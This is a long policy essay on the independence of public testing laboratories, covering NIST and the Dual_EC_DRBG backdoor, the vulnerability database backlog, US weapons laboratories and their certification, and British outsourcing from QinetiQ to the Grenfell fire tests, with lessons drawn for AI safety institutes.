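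In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had written a back door into one of them. That month NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and it withdrew its support in April 2014. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA held *e*, the secret number needed to use the back door. Most experts had avoided the generator, and few products used it, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). But the security company RSA had made it the default in a toolkit for programmers, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that covered this. RSA denied knowingly adding a back door. In 2012 intruders replaced the point *Q* in the software of Juniper Networks' firewalls with one of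 their own, probably to decrypt the traffic.

NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to review how the generator had got into its standard. The VCAT recruited seven experts, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, and Vint Cerf, a designer of the internet's basic protocols. NIST had not run its own formal investigation, but it opened its records and published its memorandum of understanding with the NSA. American law on advisory committees prevented the seven from writing a joint report, so each published their own conclusions.

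The experts found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's cryptographers, lacked enough cryptographic expertise of its own, and disregarded outsiders' concerns, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, conceded in his slides *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014) that NIST had had many reasons to reject or modify the design. NIST's dealings with the NSA were lawful and expected, since a 2002 act directs NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, on security standards.

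VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions, run open competitions where appropriate and reject the NSA's advice when necessary. It also urged NIST's leaders to seek changes to the requirement to consult the NSA wherever it hindered the best standard, but the requirement remained. NIST removed the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator from its guideline in 2015, and in 2016 it issued a final description of its process that committed it to publishing drafts and seeking public comment. It had already chosen the AES cipher through an open competition, and it later held another for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

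Publishing the design of the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator allowed outsiders to find its weakness within about a year. NIST did not withdraw the design in response, because nobody there had to answer the 2007 warning in writing and NIST trusted the NSA, which had supplied the design. AI institutes also depend on better-informed partners, including the intelligence services and the developers whose models they test, so they need enough staff of their own to judge what those partners tell them.

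### Money and staff

A government can also weaken a technical agency without disputing any of its findings. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. Its analysts add details to each reported flaw, such as its severity and the products it affects, so that organisations can decide what to repair first. This work almost stopped in February 2024.

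The Commerce Department inspector general's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traced the stoppage in analysis to a lapsed contract and lost funding. Contractors did the work, and NIST had known since July 2022 that the existing firm could not compete for the renewal. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had paid nearly $3.8 million in 2023, about half the database's budget, and did not renew its contribution. The NIST manager in charge declined to ask for more money, and senior leaders did not transfer funds until more than a month after the work had stopped.

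NIST promised to clear its backlog of unanalysed flaws by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 entries a month, and NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. In April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer analyse every flaw, and it moved the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled".

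A lack of money only partly explains this failure. The lost $3.8 million was less than 0.5% of what Congress gave NIST's laboratories in 2024, so the agency could have replaced it sooner. The inspector general mainly blamed management, which had no strategic plan for the database. NIST accepted all the recommendations, although it complained that the evaluation was incomplete.

The laboratories themselves have since come under budget pressure. Congress gave them $857.2 million in each of the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. For 2026 the Trump administration requested $707.2 million, a cut of $150 million, but Congress restored most of it and approved $843.9 million, according to the budget briefing that NIST (2026) gave its advisers in March. The wider account that pays for the laboratories rose sharply, but only because members of Congress added $405.3 million for projects they had chosen. For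 2027 the administration requested $729.2 million, and a House bill accepted the cut, providing slightly less than the request at $725.4 million, according to June figures from NIST (2026).

Staff numbers fell faster than the budget. In February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a plan to dismiss 497 people. In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary staff, none of them technical, as Axios (2025) confirmed. Many more left by other routes, and the American Institute of Physics counted more than 700 departures during the year. In 2026 CyberScoop reported remarks by the director of NIST's information technology laboratory, who said it had lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left. Cybersecurity Dive reported departures from the division that writes the cryptographic standards and runs the vulnerability database. The 2014 review had recommended that NIST hire more people with this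 expertise.

An agency with fewer cryptographers has to rely more on the NSA's, though none of this shows that anyone cut NIST to change a particular result.

### Checking how well a testing body is protected

An agency's protection from political pressure depends partly on who can dismiss its head. A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons, slows removal and gives a court reasons to review. The president can dismiss NIST's director at will, and in May 2026 the agency had only an acting director. AISI belongs to a government department, and no act of Parliament fixes its director's term. The removal of CAISI's director and the halt to its reports in 2026 make this question urgent for AI institutes.

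It also matters who can stop publication. In December 1945 the Bureau's director wrote to Forbes to correct an article that had overpraised a waterproofing paint called Aquella, and the Bureau sent copies of the letter to more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint. The governor of Georgia complained on behalf of would-be distributors, and in June 1946 the Secretary of Commerce retracted the letter. The cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), written while Astin's job was in doubt, reserved public release to the Department of Commerce. An AI institute's founding rules or its agreements with developers could contain a similar veto, so both are worth checking. A rule that the institute must publish by a set date, and give a reason for anything it withholds, would make suppression visible.

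Outside review needs reviewers who work for neither the agency nor the supplier of the technique, and who can see the underlying records and publish their conclusions. The National Academy of Sciences and the experts convened by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT) saw the records and published their conclusions, but the VCAT's experts reviewed Dual_EC_DRBG eight years after NIST had approved it. Requiring the agency to answer serious technical criticism publicly within a fixed time would be a useful safeguard.

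Finally, a reader can ask who else can repeat the test. Military engineers who evaluated AD-X2 also rejected it, which made it harder to dismiss the Bureau's result as prejudice. A published method does not guarantee agreement. When the inspector general's specialists used the industry's standard method to score 69 flaws from the vulnerability database twice, the two scores matched for only eight. To repeat a test of an AI model, a second laboratory needs access to the same version with the same safeguards on or off. If the developer gives that access to only one institute, nobody outside the two can check a favourable result or notice that a result is missing.

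## Keeping experts for decades in government-owned laboratories

NIST's scientists are civil servants, so federal pay limits and staff cuts affect them directly. The people who design American nuclear weapons work instead for contractors, in government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratories. This arrangement has kept a small, very specialised profession in public service since 1943, including more than three decades without a nuclear test.

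### How a GOCO contract works

The model dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The government needed physicists quickly, and many of them did not want to join the army, so it asked the University of California to run a new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Congress carried the arrangement into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*.

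The Department of Energy (DOE) now signs such contracts with universities, companies and consortia of the two. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) handles the three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. The work and the risks are divided like this:

| Matter | Government | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
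| Site | Owns the land, buildings and equipment | Runs and maintains them |
| Staff | Keeps a field office on site to supervise | Hires, promotes and dismisses nearly everyone else |
| Pay | Approves the overall pay plan and reimburses the cost | Sets salaries outside the civil service scales |
| Research | Sets the missions and the budget | Decides how to do the work |
| Accidents | Covers claims from nuclear accidents and most other costs | Can lose its fee and, eventually, the contract |

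The contracts can last a long time. The operator of the Ames laboratory won its contract in 2007, and the operator of Argonne won its contract in 2006. Each contract had a five-year term with up to 15 extensions for good performance, and both operators earned all 15, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The government still owns the laboratory if it drops the operator, whereas Britain no longer owns the laboratories it sold outright.

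Los Alamos has kept most of its workforce through two changes of operator. The University of California ran it for 63 years without having to compete for the contract. In 2003, after a series of management and security scandals, the Energy Secretary announced that he would put the contract out to bid. A consortium of the university, the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms took over in June 2006. Triad National Security, which the university formed with Texas A&M University and the research non-profit Battelle, replaced it in November 2018. Both times the incoming operator had to offer jobs to almost all the existing staff, so most people stayed on under the new employer. The university has been part of every operator, so these handovers are weaker evidence than a complete change of contractor would be.

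### Rules for federally funded research centres

All 16 of the department's contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), a legal category with its own rules. Gallo (2026) counts 41 of these centres across 12 sponsoring agencies in a briefing for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. They did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in the 2024 fiscal year, and their share of all such research has grown from 5% in 1953 to 17%.

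The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* allows an agency to sponsor a centre only for a long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Three conditions then define the relationship:

- **Long-term sponsorship.** The regulation encourages lasting relationships because continuity attracts good staff. Agencies may renew an agreement for up to five years at a time, after a review.
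- **Privileged access.** The centre can see government and suppliers' data that an ordinary contractor could not, including trade secrets. In return it must be free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.
- **No competition with industry.** The centre may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. It may work for other customers only when the private sector cannot supply the work.

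A company has little reason to fear showing its designs to a laboratory that is barred from competing with it, and the laboratory can accept that ban because its sponsor provides steady funding. An AI institute that wants to examine a developer's unreleased model faces the same problem and could also promise not to compete.

One objection is that a centre without competitors may grow slow and expensive. Trade associations for government contractors argue that private firms can now do much of the engineering work, and in 1997 a Pentagon advisory board found the lack of competition unjustified for much of what the Department of Defense's centres did. Since 1993 Congress has barred the department from creating new centres, and it also caps the staff time the department can buy from existing ones. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, faces no such ban and already knows how to use this kind of contract,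 since it sponsors a cybersecurity centre run by the non-profit MITRE.

### Maintaining warheads without testing them

Until 1992, American weapons designers who were unsure whether a warhead would work could test one underground. The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September of that year. Congress later banned underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested first. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, so the American halt has since depended on presidential policy.

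Congress told the laboratories to preserve weapons design skills and keep the stockpile safe and reliable without underground tests. The programme is called stockpile stewardship. Each year technicians take apart a sample of warheads and look for cracks, corrosion and other changes, and scientists study how those changes would affect the weapons. *Additional Actions Needed to Plan for Science, Technology, and Engineering Facilities* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the main experiments. Some use explosives to crush a stand-in metal until it flows like a liquid. Others, in Nevada, compress real plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Lasers and other machines briefly recreate the temperatures and pressures inside an exploding weapon. NNSA reported that in 2024 the laser facility at Livermore produced 5.2 megajoules of fusion energy in one shot, up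 from an earlier record of 3.15.

The results are used in computer models of a whole warhead. A model's predictions are of little use unless it can reproduce both the new experiments and the measurements from the thousand or so tests before 1992. Hoagland, a senior NNSA official, told the Senate that by 2025 Livermore was running full three-dimensional simulations on El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which can do 2.79 quintillion calculations a second.

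The designers then compare two numbers for each critical stage of the explosion:

- margin *M* = expected performance − minimum performance needed
- uncertainty *U* = the combined uncertainty in those two figures

The laboratories want *M* ÷ *U*, the margin divided by the uncertainty, to be comfortably above 1. Suppose, in invented units, that a warhead's first stage must release 7 units of energy to ignite the second, and that models predict it will release 10, with an uncertainty of 1.5. The margin is 3, so the ratio is 2. If ageing cuts the prediction to 8.5, the ratio falls to 1, and the laboratory has to repair the part or learn more about it.

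AI evaluators could report results in the same form, as the distance between what a model can do and the level thought dangerous, with the uncertainty in both. But they would have far less data to calibrate these estimates. The weapons laboratories can check their weapons models against a large archive of real explosions, while no AI institute has a record of catastrophes that AI caused.

Stewardship has also shown how easily an organisation can lose unwritten knowledge. In the 2000s NNSA needed to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish an old warhead. The plant had closed, few records survived and most of the material's makers had left. Engineers rebuilt the process from the documents, but their product did not work properly. They eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, which the original makers had not known. The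 problems cost about $69 million and delayed the refurbished warhead by a year.

### Rival laboratories and the annual assessment

The US government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos. After nuclear testing stopped, the competition became a way to check results, since each laboratory has people who could have designed the other's weapons and are eager to find the other's mistakes.

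The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* turns this into a yearly procedure, which President Clinton began in 1995 and Congress put into law in the defence act for 2003:

1. The director of each weapons laboratory assesses every type of warhead for which that laboratory is responsible.
2. A "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories challenges the assessment and gives its findings to the director.
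3. By 1 December the director reports the results to the secretaries responsible for the stockpile, with a summary and discussion of the red team's findings. The report must say whether any problem requires a nuclear test and, if so, why nothing else would resolve it.
4. By 1 February the Secretaries of Energy and Defense send the reports to the President "without change", adding any comments separately.
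5. By 15 March the President forwards everything to Congress. If he does not, the directors brief the defence committees themselves.

The commander of US nuclear forces writes a parallel report. The law also forbids anyone, including the President's representatives, to punish or obstruct a laboratory director who gives Congress a professional view on the nuclear stockpile. Allen Astin did not have this protection in 1953, and the heads of AISI and CAISI don't have it either.

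The certification procedure came under pressure in October 2025, when President Trump ordered the resumption of nuclear testing without making clear whether he meant explosions. The next certification still found no need to test. Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reported that the admiral nominated to command the nuclear forces endorsed it at his confirmation hearing. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators in May 2026 that the laboratory directors had again certified the stockpile, but that the President might want a test for "other reasons". The directors had kept to their finding although the President seemed to want something different, and the decision to test remained his.

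Two weaknesses remain. First, the red team reports to the director whose work it criticises. Experts from the other design laboratory can run their own calculations and experiments as a more independent check, but this is optional. Second, the reports are secret, so the public knows only what officials choose to say about their conclusions.

AISI and CAISI could review each other's tests in much the same way if developers gave both access to the same models. The rule that a minister may add comments to the findings but not edit them would be easy to copy and would cost nothing.

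### Budgets, staff and self-directed research

Keeping this expertise is expensive. NNSA's budget for the 2026 fiscal year is $25.4 billion, including $20.4 billion for weapons, and the administration has asked for $32.8 billion for 2027, according to the Department of Energy. Contractors employ about 59,000 people at NNSA's eight sites. But much of the money pays for factories. The 2027 request includes $8.8 billion for production, an increase of 65%, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). These figures are therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory of AI evaluators would cost.

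The law lets the directors of the weapons laboratories spend between 5% and 7% of their funding on research that their scientists propose. Young researchers can publish this work and build a reputation before they move to secret projects. It is also a major help in recruiting postdoctoral researchers, many of whom stay. An AI institute whose staff spend all their time testing other people's models before a release date will find it harder to keep good researchers.

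A big budget also does not guarantee that an agency will plan for its next generation of experts. The GAO found that NNSA had listed 46 investments in scientific facilities over 20 years but had not fully assessed what its scientific workforce would need, and had no plans to do so. After the audit, NNSA outlined steps to address this.

### Security lapses, overruns and micromanagement

The weapons laboratories have had many security failures, and some of the responses did more damage than the failures themselves. In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 offences over copying secret files, amid suspicions that China had stolen a warhead design. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before he pleaded guilty to one count and the judge apologised to him. Congress created NNSA during the same scare. In 2004 Los Alamos stopped work after two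 classified disks seemed to be missing and a laser injured a student's eye. The shutdown lasted seven months and cost $370 million, according to Gallo. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed and the inventory was wrong.

Bringing in a commercial operator did not end the problems at Los Alamos. In 2014 a drum of the laboratory's waste burst in an underground store, which then closed for almost three years. Workers had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. NNSA penalized the consortium by cutting its fee for the year by about 90%, but the cut came to less than $60 million, and the public paid hundreds of millions for the clean-up.

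Large projects have also run over budget. Livermore's laser facility opened in 2009, years late, and cost about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the early estimate. The GAO has kept the department's contract management on its list of areas at high risk of waste and fraud since the early 1990s, though it later narrowed the entry to NNSA and the department's clean-up office.

After each failure, the department and Congress have tended to add rules and inspectors. In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, concluded that detailed federal control had cancelled much of the benefit of using contractors. It proposed handing the laboratories to a non-profit corporation, but the government did not. In 2013 three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, complained that officials approved and rechecked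 decisions that research teams should make. In 2015 a commission set up by Congress counted more than 50 earlier reviews in four decades and gave much the same advice, that the department should say what it wants done and let the laboratories decide how.

The Department of Energy has tried to reduce its control over the contractors. Since 2002 it has moved from checking individual transactions towards checking whether each contractor's own management system catches problems. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration warned that these systems varied in quality and that the department still had to verify them. In August 2026 the department announced another revision of its operating rules in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*. Two months later Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accused NNSA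 of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight as it rushed to make the plutonium cores of warheads. Complaints of too much oversight and too little can both be true, because rules that slow down routine research may not restrain a project with strong political backing.

A government that sets up an AI laboratory on this model should expect the laboratory to lose some of its freedom after the first scandal. The think tanks recommended punishing the contractor that failed, and replacing it if necessary, instead of adding rules for all the others. This is easier if the contract provides for it from the start.

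### What the laboratories do on AI

AI developers need the laboratories' help most on nuclear weapons. American law treats information about weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, so a company cannot easily employ people to judge whether its model's answers would help someone build a bomb. NNSA staff began testing Anthropic's Claude models for this risk in 2024. NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic would not share its customers' conversations, so they agreed on a list of warning signs and tested the classifier on artificial conversations. In 2025 Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, but real users may write differently.

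The laboratories also take part in CAISI's wider testing. In November 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up a taskforce on national security risks called TRAINS. Its members include ten national laboratories, the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Edwards reported that CAISI's May 2026 agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings and let the taskforce's experts take part. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, five leading developers now give the government access before release, including OpenAI and Anthropic under earlier agreements.

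Some of the newest classified testing may bypass the laboratories. A 2026 executive order set up voluntary tests of how well AI models can hack, and the White House completed the framework in August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The order assigns the secret benchmarks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would put federally funded research centres between the developers and the NSA. The centres would run the tests and report whether a model exceeds each threshold, and the NSA's director would still decide. The proposal's estimated cost is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards.

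The proposal's main argument is that AI developers cannot influence these centres because they do not fund them. This protects the centres only from pressure by developers. The Department of Defense sponsors the centres the proposal names, and the NSA is part of that department, so a centre that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of its own sponsor.

Most of the laboratories' AI work is about using AI. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to link the laboratories' supercomputers, data and experiments and to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Edwards (2026), in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*, reports that the department signed agreements with 24 organisations that December, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In October 2026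 the department awarded $159 million to 12 projects in fields such as fusion and chip design, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

Safety testing is a smaller activity. In April 2026 Livermore and the Department of Energy's energy security office opened the Mjölnir testbed, where electricity companies and their suppliers can upload models, attack them and compare how easily they leak data or misbehave. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes it as a tool for people choosing models for the energy sector. Sandia is building a way to test AI in simulated energy infrastructure. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports on a bill that would have NIST, the department and the National Science Foundation run testbeds that use the laboratories. An earlier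 version got through committee in 2024 but did not become law.

### The laboratories as a home for AI testing

Security is the best argument for testing AI at the laboratories. They have thousands of people with security clearances, classified networks, and specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological threats. They also have computers large enough to run leading models, so testers could question a developer's model there without sending anything through the company's servers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for the weapons laboratories' scientists to use.

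A laboratory that has signed such an agreement with a company, and depends on the company's model for its research, has reasons not to publish a damaging evaluation of that model. Conflict-of-interest rules were written to stop laboratories from competing with their suppliers, and they deal less well with laboratories that are satisfied customers. A testing unit inside a laboratory would therefore need its own budget and a separate reporting line.

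Secrecy would limit the unit's usefulness to buyers of AI systems, foreign regulators and the public, who cannot see secret documents. The annual assessment works because its main readers are the President, two departments and a few congressional committees, all of whom can. Secret tests also would not get the kind of outside scrutiny that exposed the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG.

The case for long careers is also weaker in AI. A nuclear weapons designer in the United States has only one customer, the government, so Los Alamos competes for physicists when they are young and has few rivals for them later. An AI researcher in government can leave for a developer at any time, often for several times the salary. Paying more than the civil service does would narrow that gap but not close it. Knowledge of weapons also stays useful for longer because the stockpile consists of old designs, while an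 evaluator's knowledge of a particular AI model may be obsolete within a year. An AI institute may therefore gain more from people who spend two or three years in government between industry jobs than from people who stay for thirty.

CAISI has also gained scarce skills by sharing work with a private company. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI, released 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with CAISI under a joint research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and Scale supplied experts to write and review the questions. Scale hopes to sell the government more such work, the kind of interest that the rules for federally funded centers exclude.

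The laboratories are therefore most useful for questions that require classified information, such as whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct. A private company cannot legally replace them in this work, and a civil service body would take years to match them. The laboratories have no particular advantage in general testing of AI models, which needs recent industry experience and results that others can repeat.

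## Contracting out or selling public laboratories

Britain has contracted out some of its public laboratories on the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model and sold others. It later took back two that it had contracted out, the National Physical Laboratory and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, but has not bought back any that it sold. The laboratories it sold include most of its defence research agency, now the company QinetiQ, and the Building Research Establishment, which tests how building materials behave in a fire.

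### Splitting the defence laboratories

The Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) advised the Ministry of Defence on what equipment to buy and tested it. Between 1992 and 1998 the ministry's research budget fell by more than 40% in real terms, which made it hard for DERA to maintain its range of skills. In 1997 DERA's managers recommended bringing in private investors, and the government agreed the next year. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) records that the ministry never validated the managers' case, although the managers stood to gain personally.

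The ministry first favoured privatising nearly all of DERA. American defence officials worried about the parts that worked with foreign laboratories, so the ministry reviewed the agency division by division and kept the most sensitive work. About a quarter of the staff went to a new public body, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The rest of the agency became QinetiQ on 1 July 2001.

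The ministry chose which work to keep in government by how sensitive it was, and paid less attention to how hard it would be to replace. QinetiQ received the firing ranges and test facilities without competition, and in 2003 it signed a 25-year contract to run them, worth up to £5.6 billion. The National Audit Office found no comparable provider to check the price against, and told the ministry to use QinetiQ's past costs and foreign prices instead. In 2025 the ministry extended the contract to 2033 for another £1.54 billion, according to QinetiQ's *LTPA extension worth £1.54 billion to modernise test & evaluation* (2025). The company still runs 16 of the ministry's ranges and test sites.

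The split also alarmed companies that had shared designs with DERA as if it were part of the ministry, because its successor could now compete with them. Officials sorted 148,000 records by origin, which was more than the law required. But they did most of this in about seven months, and their descriptions were often too vague for a company to check what had happened to its designs. AI developers give institutes similar secrets, so an access agreement should state what happens to those secrets if the institute changes owner.

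### The sale price and the managers' gains

In September 2002 the ministry chose the Carlyle Group, an American private equity firm, as its preferred bidder for a minority stake in QinetiQ. The ministry had not yet agreed the terms of the test-range contract, which provided a large part of the company's income. Carlyle then negotiated £55 million off the value of the business. It bought 33.8% of the shares in February 2003, when all the equity was worth £125 million. Three years later QinetiQ joined the London Stock Exchange with a value of £1.3 billion, including £150 million of new money. Its ten most senior managers had invested £537,250, and their shares were then worth £107 million, about 200 times as much.

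The managers had helped shape the scheme that produced these gains. While bidding was still open, the chief executive and chairman asked the ministry to get Carlyle to improve its offer to staff, and the finance director discussed the offer with Carlyle. QinetiQ's board was also advising the ministry on the bids. The ministry approved the scheme after modelling the equity growing up to fivefold, but it grew tenfold.

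The National Audit Office concluded that the managers' gains were larger than necessary to motivate them. The Ministry of Defence rejected the charge of "commercial naivety" and replied that the gains depended on growth in the company's value, from which taxpayers also benefited. The ministry had received £576 million after costs by October 2007 and still held shares worth £235 million. The auditors estimated that it could have made £90 million more, and the *Twenty-Fourth Report* of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee repeated this figure. The auditors called the value for money "mixed" because the ministry had sold the first stake too cheaply but had made the business more secure.

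### Independent advice from a company with other customers

QinetiQ advised the Ministry of Defence on what to buy while also working for companies that wanted to sell to it. The ministry therefore required QinetiQ to report every possible conflict of interest and propose a "firewall", which usually meant separate teams, computers and files. The ministry could force QinetiQ to withdraw its bid if a firewall was not enough and the ministry had no other independent adviser. QinetiQ reported more than 310 possible conflicts in the first five years. It set up firewalls in 43% of cases and dropped the work in 21%, and the ministry saw no conflict in the rest. The auditors thought the system was working, but nobody independent of the ministry and the company checked whether the firewalls worked.

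Firewalls do not ensure good advice. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it was acceptably safe, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the loss, found that QinetiQ had not read BAE's reports properly and should not have signed off its work. He called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", The Independent reported. BAE had also misled QinetiQ about how much work remained, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The ministry still owned most of QinetiQ at the time, so the profit motive cannot be the whole explanation. Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry, which had been increasingly moving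 work to industry.

### Two laboratories that returned to public ownership

The National Physical Laboratory maintains Britain's measurement standards, as NIST does in the United States. The services company Serco ran it from 1995. In 1998 the government signed a separate 25-year contract with a company owned by Serco and the builder John Laing for 16 new laboratory modules. The modules would cost about £96 million to build, and the government would pay £11.5 million a year once they were ready, according to the National Audit Office (2006). The builders could not meet the strict limits on temperature and noise, and the phases ran more than two years late on average. The government ended the contract in 2004.

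The National Audit Office's *The termination of the PFI contract for the National Physical Laboratory* reported that taxpayers avoided most of the cost of the failure. But the department's own expert advisers had raised concerns about the design, and it had not pressed for a solution because it wanted the cost to stay "unambiguously with the private sector", according to the trade magazine Building. Intervening might have made the department liable.

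In 2012 the science minister, David Willetts, decided not to renew Serco's contract to run the laboratory. He wanted university partners and possibly a postgraduate institute, and thought this would be difficult under an extended contract, according to Times Higher Education's *Minister eyes postgraduate plan for national lab* (2012). He did not accuse Serco of poor science. The government took ownership of the operating company on 1 January 2015. Public ownership did not create competition either. In 2025 the government awarded the laboratory a £15.8 million contract directly, saying that nobody else could do the work.

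The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, had private operators from 1993. In November 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would take over from a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Jacobs and Serco, whose contract was due to run until 2025. It did so on 1 July 2021. The ministry said that removing the commercial arrangements would make it more agile in managing the nuclear deterrent, and a 2019 review had found that direct control would be better value, according to Shephard Media's *UK MoD says AWE sites to revert to public ownership*. The ministry has still had to take on new costs, including a Crown guarantee for the establishment's pension scheme in 2022.

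Both changes were fairly simple because the state had never sold the sites. RUSI's *No Go for GOCO* explains that a separate company, AWE plc, employed the establishment's staff. They kept the same employer when the ministry took over that company. Buying back QinetiQ would mean paying its shareholders the market price.

### The Building Research Establishment

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower with combustible cladding and insulation. The public inquiry traced part of the failure to the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former state laboratory that the government privatised in March 1997. A charity came to own BRE, so BRE had no outside investors to pay, but it had to earn its income from customers.

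BRE had made serious mistakes before privatisation. In 1991 a fire climbed the full height of Knowsley Heights, an 11-storey block near Liverpool. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that BRE's investigators made a "basic error" by taking "Class 0", a rating for the surface of a material, to mean that the material was non-combustible. In their report, the investigators blamed missing fire barriers behind the panels and did not mention that the panels themselves could burn. In 1994 a BRE scientist tested Class 0 sheeting on a nine-metre wall with no fire barriers, and the fire spread over its full height. The rating was still in the government's guidance when Grenfell Tower burned.

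After 1997 the department responsible for building rules had to pay BRE for advice and did so only occasionally. In 2001 it paid for a large test of aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type later fitted to Grenfell Tower. The panels burned violently, but the department did not publish the result or tighten its guidance.

Manufacturers were also paying BRE to test their products. In the main test, BS 8414, a laboratory lights a fire at the base of a tall mock-up wall and measures how far the fire spreads. The manufacturer chooses the wall's design. In 2014 the insulation maker Celotex placed fire-resistant boards at critical points so that its wall would pass. The inquiry found BRE complicit, and BRE's report omitted the boards. Celotex marketed the insulation for tall buildings, and builders put it on Grenfell Tower. BRE staff had also advised manufacturers on how to pass, and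 BRE sometimes put keeping customers ahead of rigour.

Outside checks failed as well. The UK Accreditation Service, which assesses testing laboratories, relied too much on the laboratories' honesty. One official in the department, Brian Martin, who had worked for BRE for nine years, was responsible for the fire guidance from day to day. The inquiry found that his superiors gave him too much freedom and that he did not tell them about serious risks he knew of.

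Privatisation made old mistakes harder to correct. A manufacturer that pays for a test can choose what the laboratory tests and keep a failure secret, and a laboratory that depends on fees has a reason to agree. Government scientists who regularly ran such tests might have asked for the drawings of Celotex's wall. But the department had transferred its scientists to the company that ran the test and had few people left who could question the result.

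The Grenfell inquiry recommended a chief construction adviser with a budget and staff, and a single regulator that would also test and certify products. It did not propose taking BRE back into public ownership, as the historian Shane Ewen noted in *Grenfell inquiry*. The government agreed to a single regulator but refused to let it do the testing, because that would create a new conflict of interest.

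### What outsourcing can offer

The defence ministry had good reasons to change DERA. A private company could offer better pay for scarce skills, borrow to invest and work for more customers, while the ministry's research budget was shrinking. QinetiQ's revenue rose by 36% and its operating profit by 261% between 2003 and 2006. The test ranges also benefited. Previously, every customer paid a share of the fixed costs, so trials were very expensive, customers stayed away and too little was invested in the equipment. Under the new contract, the ministry paid the fixed costs centrally, which it could have done without selling anything.

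The evidence that privatisation brought DERA's science a wider range of customers is weaker. Most of QinetiQ's growth came from buying American companies, and its British revenue rose by only 3% between 2003 and 2006. Its division for commercialising past research was still losing £6.9 million a year in 2007.

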